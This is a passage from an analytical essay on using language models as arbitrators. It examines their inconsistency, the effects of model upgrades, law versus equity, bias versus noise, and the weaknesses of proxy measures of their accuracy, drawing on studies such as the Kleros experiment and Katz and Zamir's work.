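*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models often judge the same answers inconsistently. Models scored answers from 1 to 5 and, separately, chose between the same answers in pairs. The scores conflicted with the choices in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o. Many of these conflicts are mild. The count includes pairs in which a model preferred one answer but gave both the same score, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences.

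Some of the choices also conflicted. A model might prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C. Such contradictions appeared in 15% of groups of five answers from Llama-3.1-70B and 24% of those from GPT-4o. If an arbiter did this with three proposed settlements, the winner could depend on which two it compared first.

Wang and colleagues reduced both problems by using the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, instead of only its final score or choice. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts between scores and choices fell from 23% to 15%, and groups with a contradiction fell from 15% to 4%. A good part of this inconsistency therefore comes from how people question the model and read its answers, and better design can remove it.

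#### Evidence that models can agree

The legal scholars Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, report a much more favourable result. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which the clause would matter, and asked readers to predict what the hidden clause said. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. Different models with different prompts "kept returning the same answer".

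In earlier work, Arbel and Hoffman argued that courts could use language models to interpret contracts. Critics objected that models can answer differently when a question is reworded. Purushothama and colleagues report that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi rewrote five of Arbel and Hoffman's scenarios in 2,000 ways each and found that models' answers depended considerably on the wording.

Both findings could be right. Arbel and Hoffman's models were almost perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. When a contract agrees with ordinary business practice, most models will probably find the answer however the question is worded. Disputes that reach an arbitrator are likely to be harder on average, because parties have good reason to settle when the answer is clear. Small consumer claims may be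 an exception, since many people file them without a lawyer to tell them they will lose.

### Changing the model: the Kleros experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a provider changes models comes from an experiment on real disputes, which Ast, George and Dean report in their Wolters Kluwer article on arbitrator selection. They used 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Lemon sends some complaints to Kleros, a dispute-resolution business that the three run or supervise, where randomly chosen members of the public act as jurors. The researchers gave each model the same instructions and decision rules that the jurors had received.

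They first compared two companies' models. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 of the 99 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to what the human jurors had decided. They then ran the same files through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the 11 that changed, 10 went from the consumer to the company and one went the other way. The full results follow from those figures:

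| | Opus 4.8: consumer wins | Opus 4.8: company wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7: consumer wins** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Opus 4.7: company wins** | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| **Total** | 5 | 94 | 99 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reached the same decision in 88 of 99 cases (89%), but a program that always ruled for the company would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85. Only 4 of the 14 consumers who won under Opus 4.7 would also have won under Opus 4.8.

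Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It measures how far two decision-makers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two versions had ruled for consumers at their actual rates but picked the cases at random, they would have agreed with this probability:

(14/99 × 5/99) + (85/99 × 94/99) ≈ 0.82

Kappa is the agreement gained over chance, divided by the most that anyone could gain:

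(0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.37

So the two versions achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa tends to be low when one outcome is rare, as consumer wins were here, so this figure can't be fairly compared with one from disputes in which each side won about equally often.

The researchers do not report running either version twice on the same files, so some of the 11 changes may be run-to-run noise. But noise alone is unlikely to explain their direction. If the versions differed only by chance, each change would be as likely to help the consumer as the company, and a split at least as lopsided as 10–1 would occur about 1% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.01).

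The models' written reasons suggest that Opus 4.8 was stricter than Opus 4.7 about making claimants prove their case from the documents on file, and that it tended to read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still hadn't proved the claim.

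A lawyer could defend either view of who has to prove what. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.8 may be the more consistent of the two from case to case. But customers who filed after the upgrade would face a different burden of proof from those who filed before it, and neither group would know.

Switching from Claude to ChatGPT may have changed no more decisions than upgrading Claude did. The two Claude versions agreed on 88 of the 99 cases. The article doesn't give the number of cases that ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 decided differently, but their totals of 3 and 14 consumer wins mean that they agreed on between 82 and 88.

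Kleros sells decisions by panels of human jurors, so it benefits if people distrust single AI judges. The sample is also small and comes from one company's complaints. The authors have made their data available, so others should be able to check the result fairly easily.

### Whether fixing the version solves this

One response is to name the model in the contract. Hall proposes this for prediction markets, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest "Choice of Model" clauses for contracts in general. Such a clause would have protected Lemon's customers from the change between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, as long as everyone could still use the older version when a dispute arose.

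The same model may not remain available. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. It also retired some of the models that Ayyagari wanted to rank, so the study used their nearest available successors. A joint venture may run for ten years before the partners fall out, and by then a hosted model named in the contract will very probably be gone. The parties could instead choose a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can download. They or their arbitration provider could then store a copy, though someone would have to maintain suitable software and hardware to run it.

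Even knowing which version decided a case takes some care, because AI companies let customers request the "latest" model without giving a version number. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested one model this way and did not record which version answered in its main tests. The researchers sent another 2,250 requests on the same day, and a single version answered all of them, so the omission probably made no difference. But a small arbitration provider could easily make the same omission and not discover it until a losing party asked which version had decided the case.

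#### Making each run reproducible

Fixing a model's version doesn't stop its answers from varying between runs, as Ayyagari's results show. This is a particular problem for Hall's markets. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that a trader who lost could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite answer, leaving no definitive result to check against.

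Engineers know how to make a model give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Thinking Machines describes ways to make a model do its calculations in the same order regardless of batch size, which makes the model somewhat slower. Bankless reports that another company, EigenAI, claims identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs, as long as everyone uses the same type of chip. With such a system, anyone could verify that the provider had run the agreed model on the agreed file.

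Reproducibility makes a decision checkable, but a small change of wording could still reverse the decision in a close case. It would also make a close case harder to notice, because 20 runs on the same file would give 20 identical answers. To find out how secure the result was, a party would have to vary the wording of the file instead of running it again.

#### When the law changes

A fixed model also keeps the knowledge of the law it had when the developer trained it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on Indian contract law. The model was right in all 20 cases on contract formation, which is settled law, but in only 7 of 10 on remedies, which a 2018 statute had changed. Its errors tended to repeat the old law, even though the statute was years older than the model.

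Models also make the opposite mistake. Courts often have to apply an earlier version of a statute because the events happened while it was in force. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine main model configurations were right in more than 70% of cases under the new version of a law and less than 25% under the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, got 41% of the old-law cases right with little reasoning effort and 33% with the most. This would be a serious weakness in arbitration, where disputes often concern contracts signed years earlier.

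A provider can give the model the right statute along with the case file, as the American Arbitration Association does by restricting its system to a defined body of legal material. That should help, but *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models have difficulty distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones among those supplied to them. Someone must also keep the legal material up to date, so the system changes even though the model doesn't. Some of that change is desirable, because two claims under different laws are not equivalent cases.

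Most providers will eventually have to upgrade the model as well. Before switching, they could run a set of old files through both versions, as the Kleros researchers did, but they would need a larger set. Ninety-nine files were enough to reveal a 10–1 split among the 11 changes. An 8–3 split, however, could easily have occurred by chance (sign test, p = 0.23). A provider would need more than 300 files to detect a tilt of that size reliably.

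## Whether deciding like cases alike makes the decisions fair

If a provider solved every problem in the last section, its AI arbiter would decide the same dispute the same way, however the parties worded it and whichever version of the model was running. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument would then hold. But the arbiter could still treat one side badly in every case, so consistency alone doesn't make its decisions fair.

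### What the principle rules out and what it leaves open

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares, or unequal people receive equal ones. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its usual modern form in *The Concept of Law* (1961): "Treat like cases alike and different cases differently". Hart considered this a central element of justice, and most lawyers would agree.

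The principle of deciding like cases alike rules out bribery and favouritism, since neither a bribe nor a friendship is a relevant difference between two cases. It also rules out the kind of luck found in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment, where the sentence depended heavily on which judge read the file. A defendant who drew a harsh judge could complain under this principle without showing what the right sentence was.

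Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, and somebody has to decide which similarities and differences count. Until then, Hart wrote, the principle of treating like cases alike is "an empty form". Aristotle noticed the same difficulty. People agree that shares should follow merit, he wrote, but democrats take merit to mean free birth, oligarchs take it to mean wealth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to mean virtue.

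The Lemon customer disputed a charge on a dormant card. Suppose another customer disputes a charge on a card in daily use, and in both cases the company has no evidence that the customer authorised it. An arbiter that considers only what each side has proved would decide both cases the same way, but one that treats sudden activity on a dormant card as a sign of fraud might decide them differently. Either arbiter could decide thousands of complaints without contradicting itself.

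The legal scholar Edward Levi described legal reasoning as finding similarities between cases and drawing a rule from them. The blogger benrinker points out that the rule therefore depends on which similarities are chosen.

Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that judges sometimes cannot make this choice by applying the law more carefully. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) gives their three kinds of hard case. In the first, technology or society has produced facts that the lawmakers never anticipated. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to show whether they meet it. In the third, the judge must weigh considerations that have no common measure. In all three, they argue, the judge has to take a position on disputed values. An AI arbiter will also take a position, based on its training or instructions, and if it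 is consistent it will take the same one every time.

A consistent arbiter may also be applying a bad rule. Hart's example was a law that bars Black people from public parks. Officials could administer it impartially, punishing only people who had broken it, and only after a proper trial. Hart was willing to say that they had applied the law justly, though the law itself was unjust. One less shocking equivalent in arbitration would be a contract term that makes the company's own records conclusive proof of what a customer owes. An arbiter that enforces this term against every customer has treated them all alike.

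The legal scholar Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing. Once a rule settles what each person should get, anyone who follows it already treats like cases alike. Someone who breaks the rule wrongs the person concerned, however others were treated.

Consistency has some value of its own, mostly when a rule allows several acceptable outcomes, as rules often do. If a builder leaves a family without a kitchen for two months, a sensible arbitrator might award $3,000 or $5,000 for the inconvenience, and neither figure would be wrong. But if two neighbours suffer the same delay and one gets $3,000 while the other gets $5,000, the first can fairly complain, but only because the other got more.

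### Equity

Aristotle also thought that following a good rule consistently could be unjust. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so sooner or later a case will come up that they didn't foresee and that their rule handles badly. He argued that the judge should then correct the rule by asking what the lawmaker would have said about that case. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

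The *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that sets a penalty for wounding someone with an iron weapon. A man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring is guilty under the words of the law, but he is hardly the kind of offender it was meant for. In the same passage, Aristotle writes that an arbitrator looks to equity while a juror looks to the law, and that people invented arbitration so that equity would prevail.

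Modern arbitrators usually have less freedom than that. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations text on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, arbitrators may decide by fairness instead of law only if the parties have expressly authorised it. A firm that signs an ordinary arbitration clause has asked for a decision according to law, and could reasonably object if the arbitrator departed from the contract to help a likeable opponent. But contracts and contract law contain many open terms, such as "good faith" and "reasonable time", that leave an arbitrator some room to consider the particular case.

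Equity is compatible with treating like cases alike. If one man with a ring goes free, the next should too. It is hard to notice that the ring matters when the law doesn't mention rings. A provider can test an AI arbiter for consistency on the kinds of case it already knows, but it can't easily write a test for a fact that nobody has thought of.

### Judges and GPT models on the same cases

Researchers have given models the same case files that they or others had earlier given to real judges. The human half of the first comparison comes from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. In their experiment, 32 US federal judges each had 55 minutes to work on an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and also whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

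The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The model followed precedent closely, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Law students who took part in the experiment had done much the same.

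Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

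People disagree about whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better. The columnist Jason Willick wrote in the Washington Post that the result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal). Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided like a student, so anyone who rates it above the judges must also rate students above judges. Posner made the same point in a lecture by asking the audience whether they would want law students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

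That argument is weaker than it looks, because judges are better than students at most of the job but could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. The judges' written reasons also count against the favourable reading. Spamann and Klöhn found that these reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Aristotle's judge corrects the rule openly and can explain why. If a judge is moved by sympathy but writes about precedent, the losing side cannot answer the real reason, which even the judge may not be aware of.

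Norton describes a more open way to handle a harsh rule. If the law compels a bad result, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers that they may get a ruling they regret, and suggests they settle. An AI arbiter could do most of this, applying the contract as written and telling the human arbitrator that the result looks harsh and why.

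#### GPT-5 and the car accident case

It is also uncertain how much sympathy sways judges. The war crimes experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the true difference could be much smaller than 45 percent. In a larger experiment, reported in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a realistic car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. Whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic made no detectable difference to their decisions.

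The main question in that case was which state's law applied. Some judges had to decide as if they sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others had to decide as if they sat in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A rule fixes in advance which facts count, while a standard lets the judge decide how much each fact matters.

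In 2026, Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. The choice was between Kansas and Nebraska law, so choosing at random would have done about as well as the judges.

GPT-5's score of 100% is good evidence that it can apply this piece of law reliably, but much weaker evidence of how it would do across a year's worth of different disputes. The 61 judges were separate decision-makers, while GPT-5 was a single one answering variations of one case repeatedly. If it had misunderstood the law on this point, it could have scored close to 0% just as consistently. Klerman and Spamann had also published their study several years earlier, so GPT-5's training data may have included a discussion of the problem.

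Posner and Saran, following Klerman and Spamann, counted any departure from the law as an error. But they acknowledge that a standard gives judges discretion, so a judge who weighed the facts differently from the researchers may have been doing the job properly.

The reply accounts for only some of the errors, because judges also went wrong under the Wyoming rule, which leaves little to weigh. The departures under the South Dakota standard don't look much like careful attention to the case either. Summarizing the experiment in *Law Matters*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule, and that there was some bias towards plaintiffs under both approaches. Habit explains this pattern at least as well as equity does.

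Still, the reply is a useful warning about how to read a model's perfect score. If a question leaves room for judgement, a model's consistent answer reflects only one way of judging it, and so does the researchers' answer key. That is fine for a contract deadline, but it is less clear that any key should exist for "reasonable time". Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) covers a study that compared chatbots with people on what a reasonable person would think or do. The chatbots came close in some areas but also showed "worrisome trends".

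### Law or justice, but not both

Both of Posner and Saran's experiments used a single case. For *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments using short invented cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice. They collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges.

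People tended to balance law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions emphasised. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but they were still far more rigid than the people.

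This suggests that a few words in a prompt could decide many cases. A human arbitrator told to "apply the contract" will usually still hesitate to rule against a supplier who missed a deadline by an hour because of a flood. If these models are typical, an AI arbiter given that instruction would rule against the supplier, and one told to do what is fairest might ignore the deadline altogether. Forethought's proposed service, which would look for the fairest overall result, would therefore risk disregarding contract terms, while a system restricted to contract and statute would risk enforcing them regardless of circumstances. Whoever writes the instruction in effect chooses between law and equity for every party that uses the service, perhaps without meaning to.

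Katz has found a similar difference in how people and models treat contracts outside the courtroom. In experiments described on Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up a contractual right, or even shared a loss, when the other side was in genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. This matters particularly for mediation, where disputes often end with an offer to share the loss.

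Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Part of that gap is expected, because each model was a single decision-maker and the people were many, but parties choosing between an AI and human arbitrators are also choosing between one decision-maker and many possible ones. On this evidence, the model would give them a more predictable result, at least when the wording of the file stays the same. Katz and Zamir consider low variation generally a virtue, but one with drawbacks.

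All of these models are now at least a generation old. Newer ones may balance law and justice better, or at least do so when instructed. GPT-5's performance on the car accident case doesn't show whether they can, because the right answer there was to apply the law.

### When a consistent arbiter is less fair than a noisy one

A consistent arbiter may also be wrong by a similar amount, and in the same direction, in case after case. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, illustrates the general point with an absurd survey that estimates the surface temperature of the sun by asking people who eat breakfast cereal. With a large enough sample, the survey would give nearly the same answer every time, but it still wouldn't measure the sun's temperature.

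Statisticians have a formula for how bias and noise combine. Take the difference between the award and the correct amount, and call it the error. Each error is the sum of two parts, *b* and *n*. The bias, *b*, is the average error over all cases. The remainder, *n*, varies from case to case and averages zero, and its standard deviation is the noise. Squaring the error and averaging over all cases gives:

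average of (*b* + *n*)² = *b*² + 2*b* × (average of *n*) + (average of *n*²)

The middle term vanishes because *n* averages zero, which leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Squaring the errors makes a $40 mistake count four times as much as a $20 mistake. It also makes bias and noise interchangeable in the total, so removing either reduces a system's error.

Suppose 1,000 customers have valid claims against the same company. Human arbitrators get the amount right on average, but individual awards vary around the right figure with a standard deviation of $20. An AI arbiter varies by only $2 but awards $15 too little on average. (The figures are invented.)

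| | Human arbitrators | AI arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $0 | $15 too little |
| Noise | $20 | $2 |
| Mean squared error | 0² + 20² = 400 | 15² + 2² = 229 |
| Total error over 1,000 cases | around $0, with a standard deviation of $632 | around $15,000 too little, with a standard deviation of $63 |

The AI is more accurate per case by this measure, and would remain so until its bias reached $19.90. But it moves $15,000 from the customers to the company. The human errors largely cancel in the total. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of $20 × √1,000, or about $632, so the company's total payment will very probably be within $1,300 of what it should have been.

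If the human errors follow a bell curve, the human award would be closer to the right amount than the AI's in about 55% of cases, even though the AI has the lower mean squared error (229 against 400). The AI's figure is lower because it avoids the humans' worst mistakes. Almost every customer gets too little from the AI, compared with half of them under the human arbitrators. A customer who wants as much of the money owed as possible should therefore prefer the humans, and the company should prefer the AI.

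Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* that errors in a noisy system add up instead of cancelling, because paying one customer $40 too much does nothing for another who gets $40 too little. This is right for the individual customers, and it's a good reason to care about noise. But the company takes part in all 1,000 cases, so for the company the overpayments and underpayments cancel. Similarly, if an arbiter's mistakes fall randomly on tenants and landlords, neither group loses much overall, though some of their members do.

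The example favors the human arbitrators by assuming that they have no bias. If they also awarded $10 too little on average, their mean squared error would rise to 500 and customers would lose $10,000 in total. The judges Klerman and Spamann studied leaned towards plaintiffs, and an arbitrator who hopes for more work from a company has some reason to lean towards the company.

A known bias is also much easier to correct than noise. If the provider found that its system underpaid by $15, it could add $15 to every award, and the mean squared error would fall from 229 to 4. No fixed adjustment can do this for 50 arbitrators who each err differently. This may be the best argument for a consistent AI arbiter, but it only works if somebody finds the bias.

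### Testing for bias by changing one fact

Some biases can be found by changing a fact that should make no difference and running the case again. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts that covered 65 characteristics. Some concerned the defendant or victim, such as sex, wealth and ethnicity. Others concerned the procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court, or whether the trial was broadcast online. Legal experts removed combinations where the characteristic could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The models then had to give a prison sentence in months.

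With the temperature at 0, changing one of these characteristics changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. To separate bias from chance, Hu and colleagues ran 96 checks on each model, testing whether each characteristic moved sentences in a consistent direction. At the looser of their two significance thresholds, about 10 of the 96 checks would look like bias by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had clearly more than that.

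The models' biases often matched those that earlier research had found in human judges. Where sex or household registration made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences and defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. The defendant's wealth significantly affected 10 of the 13 models for which the researchers give a count.

The tests show that these biases exist but not how much they would harm any defendant, because a statistically significant bias can still be very small. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and didn't reason before answering. They were too inaccurate to use as judges, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. However, newer models in the sample were not clearly less biased than older ones, and the one reasoning model that the researchers discuss did not do significantly better. Arbitration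 is a different task from sentencing, but an arbitrator also sees many facts that shouldn't affect the decision, such as whether a party is a famous company or has a lawyer.

#### Noise can hide bias

Hu and colleagues found more detectable biases in the more consistent models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced the number of biases they detected. They suggest in their conclusions that randomness may reduce bias, and elsewhere that randomness may only hide it. The second explanation seems much more likely, because random variation makes a bias harder to detect even when the bias is no smaller.

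A model might give women sentences that are, on average, one month shorter than men's for the same crime. A researcher could test for this bias by comparing 1,000 pairs of files, each matching a woman with a man. If the difference between the two sentences in a pair has a standard deviation of 5 months, the average difference has a standard error of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 months. The one-month bias is more than six times that, so it is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 40 months, the standard error is about 1.3 months, and the same bias can't reliably be distinguished from chance, even though it benefits women just as much.

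A noisy arbiter can look fairer than a consistent one because its bias is harder to see. This is a point in favour of consistent AI arbiters. Human judges' biases are also harder to measure, because nobody can give the same judge the same case 1,000 times.

In the study, models whose sentences came closer to the real ones tended to show more bias. The researchers attribute this to models learning judges' prejudices as they learn to predict their decisions. This is a concern for providers that train on past decisions, such as the American Arbitration Association. If the association's past arbitrators tended to favour, say, contractors with professional paperwork, a model could learn that tendency and apply it in every case. A human reviewer with the same habits might see nothing wrong with the draft. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the association could check by changing the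 relevant details in old files.

Such a test doesn't require anyone to know the right sentence or award, because two files that differ only in the defendant's wealth should get the same result, whatever the right result is. But the test can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. The AI arbiter in the example above underpays every customer by about $15, rich or poor, man or woman. Changing a customer's wealth or sex wouldn't change the award, so the arbiter would pass. Someone would have to know what the customers were owed to find the error.

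## What a record of past decisions measures

Real disputes usually have no ground truth, meaning an independent correct answer about what the customers were owed. Step 3 of the argument, that people can check an AI arbiter's past decisions, therefore depends on substitutes. A provider can compare the AI's decisions with those of human experts or with the settlements that parties reached. It can also measure how often courts overturn awards, losers pay, parties are satisfied, and each side wins. All of these provide some evidence, but an arbiter that is often wrong could do well on most of them.

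### Agreement with human experts

Comparing an AI's decisions with those of experts shows whether the parties would probably have got a different result from a person. But if the experts share a mistake, the AI scores well by repeating it. Having experts mark the decisions is also slow and expensive, so developers often use a second model instead.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested that shortcut on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Three models each wrote a judgment on a case the researchers had not seen in advance. The exam committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o also marked them, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

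| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o hardly distinguished the best judgment from one that the committee considered nearly worthless. GPT-4o and the committee disagreed most about the law. The committee gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave all three 28. Even the committee at first thought the judgments were legally valid, and found the errors only on closer reading. That is worrying for any system in which a busy arbitrator reviews a fluent draft.

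The committee also found that Claude had reached a largely correct result for bad reasons, some of which relied on provisions that don't exist. In a record that listed only who won, this decision would look like a success.

The study covers three judgments on a single case, and GPT-4o is a model from 2024. The committee marked the papers after the human candidates had finished, so it may have been harsher on those papers than on a person's work. Newer models are probably better markers, but a provider would have to check that by comparing them with people.

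AI marking did better in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Language models played the parties and the mediator in 330 real Chinese civil disputes, producing more than 14,000 simulated mediations. Models then rated how satisfied the parties were, how far they agreed on the main issues, and how likely they were to end up in court. For each measure, three legal experts rated 50 of the same cases. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

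| | Experts with each other | Best model with the experts' majority | Models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.409–0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.820–0.905 |
| Risk of litigation | 0.613 | 0.704 | 0.679–0.765 |

The models' agreement with the experts on satisfaction was low, at 0.358, but the experts agreed with each other no better. This comparison slightly favors the models, because they were measured against the majority view of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's view. Still, the low figure probably reflects the difficulty of judging satisfaction from a transcript more than any special weakness of the models.

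More troubling, the last column shows that the models' ratings of consensus agreed with each other far more than with the experts' ratings. A developer that checked one model's ratings only against another's would see a kappa of 0.8 or 0.9 and might mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Arbitrus and its 100 invented cases

A company can also grade its system on things that are easier to check than the result. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator from a company that Gandall and McLaren run. The paper claims that Arbitrus "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now".

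In a test of Arbitrus, a language model wrote opposing briefs for 100 fictional disputes, and Arbitrus wrote an award in each. Human researchers then checked the awards for invented facts or cases, unanswered questions, and legal authorities that didn't fit the dispute. They found two ill-fitting authorities and none of the other problems.

None of these grades depends on whether the right side won. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best answer, rather than an adequate one, would take much more research, if it is possible at all. Human arbitrators didn't decide the same cases, so the test can't support the claim that Arbitrus does as well as they do.

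One of the published awards shows what this kind of grading can miss. A Louisiana builder claimed $180,000, and the customer replied that the work was late and substandard. The arbitrator relied on an earlier case in which, according to the award, an appeal court overturned a builder's early win because the quality of the work was in genuine dispute. The arbitrator then concluded that the genuine dispute over quality in this case required a ruling for the builder. But a genuine dispute about the facts is a reason to investigate them and doesn't by itself justify a ruling for either side. The builder may well have deserved the money, but the award doesn't establish that, and the graders found no fault with it.

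Results like these can sound stronger when others repeat them. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, write that the Arbitrus study "points to excellent performances". Their footnote explains that the study found no hallucinations or incomplete responses, but someone who read only the main text could easily think that the awards were correct.

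*Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges and 378 submissions from a wargaming exercise, makes no claim about the judges' accuracy, because the exercise had no correct answers and no human panel judged the same submissions.

### Closeness to the settlement

The developer of an experimental service called Claudius ADR wrote a series of prompts that lead a model through a dispute in stages. The model summarises the case, lists the possible outcomes at trial, estimates their probabilities, calculates an expected value and suggests a settlement. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* reports that the developer tried this on twelve anonymised disputes that had already settled. In all twelve, the model's figure was within 10% of the actual settlement.

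The result is much less impressive because the developer got it after having "finessed the prompts with sufficient care", apparently on the same twelve disputes. If a typical version of the prompts gets within 10% in 80% of disputes, its chance of doing so in all twelve is 0.8¹², or about 7%. But someone who tried 30 such versions would have an 88% chance of finding at least one with a perfect score if their results were independent, and a lower chance in practice because they wouldn't be. Running the final prompts, unchanged, on twelve new disputes would test whether they work beyond the original twelve.

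It would also help to know how well a crude guess does. If the files contained the parties' earlier offers, the midpoint between them might often come close too. All twelve disputes had settled, so the test can't show what the model would suggest when no figure was acceptable to both sides.

Even a perfect score on new disputes would mean different things for a mediator and an arbitrator. A mediator wants a figure that both sides will accept, so past settlements are a sensible target. But people settle for less than they are owed when they need the money soon or can't afford a lawyer. If a supplier is owed $100,000 and takes $60,000 to avoid bankruptcy, a model that predicted $60,000 would be accurate, but an arbitrator who awarded that amount would underpay the supplier by $40,000.

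### Court challenges, compliance and satisfaction

One advantage of court challenges is that the provider doesn't control the result. For *Challenging and Enforcing International Arbitral Awards in U.S. Federal Courts*, Drahozal, Childress and colleagues (2024) collected 960 petitions filed between 2011 and 2019. In Wolters Kluwer's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?*, they report that when the losing side contested the outcome, courts accepted a substantive challenge only 5.7% of the time.

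The other 94% of awards were not necessarily right, because US courts may not overturn an award for an ordinary mistake. LeRoy and Feuille found that courts overturned 8% of the employment awards they reviewed under the usual narrow standard between 1977 and 2003. Some parties in those years had agreed to a full review of facts and law, which the Supreme Court later ruled out in *Hall Street*. Nine appeals courts carried out such reviews, and five of them overturned the award. The sample is small, and parties who ask for full review may have unusual disputes, but the contrast suggests that many awards survive mainly because courts review them so narrowly.

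Most awards never reach a court. According to the Federal Bar Association (2016), losing parties appeal about 20% of civil judgments in US federal trial courts. The rate in arbitration is about half that, but this figure is anecdotal because arbitration institutions are reluctant to release data. The rate for small claims is probably much lower, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

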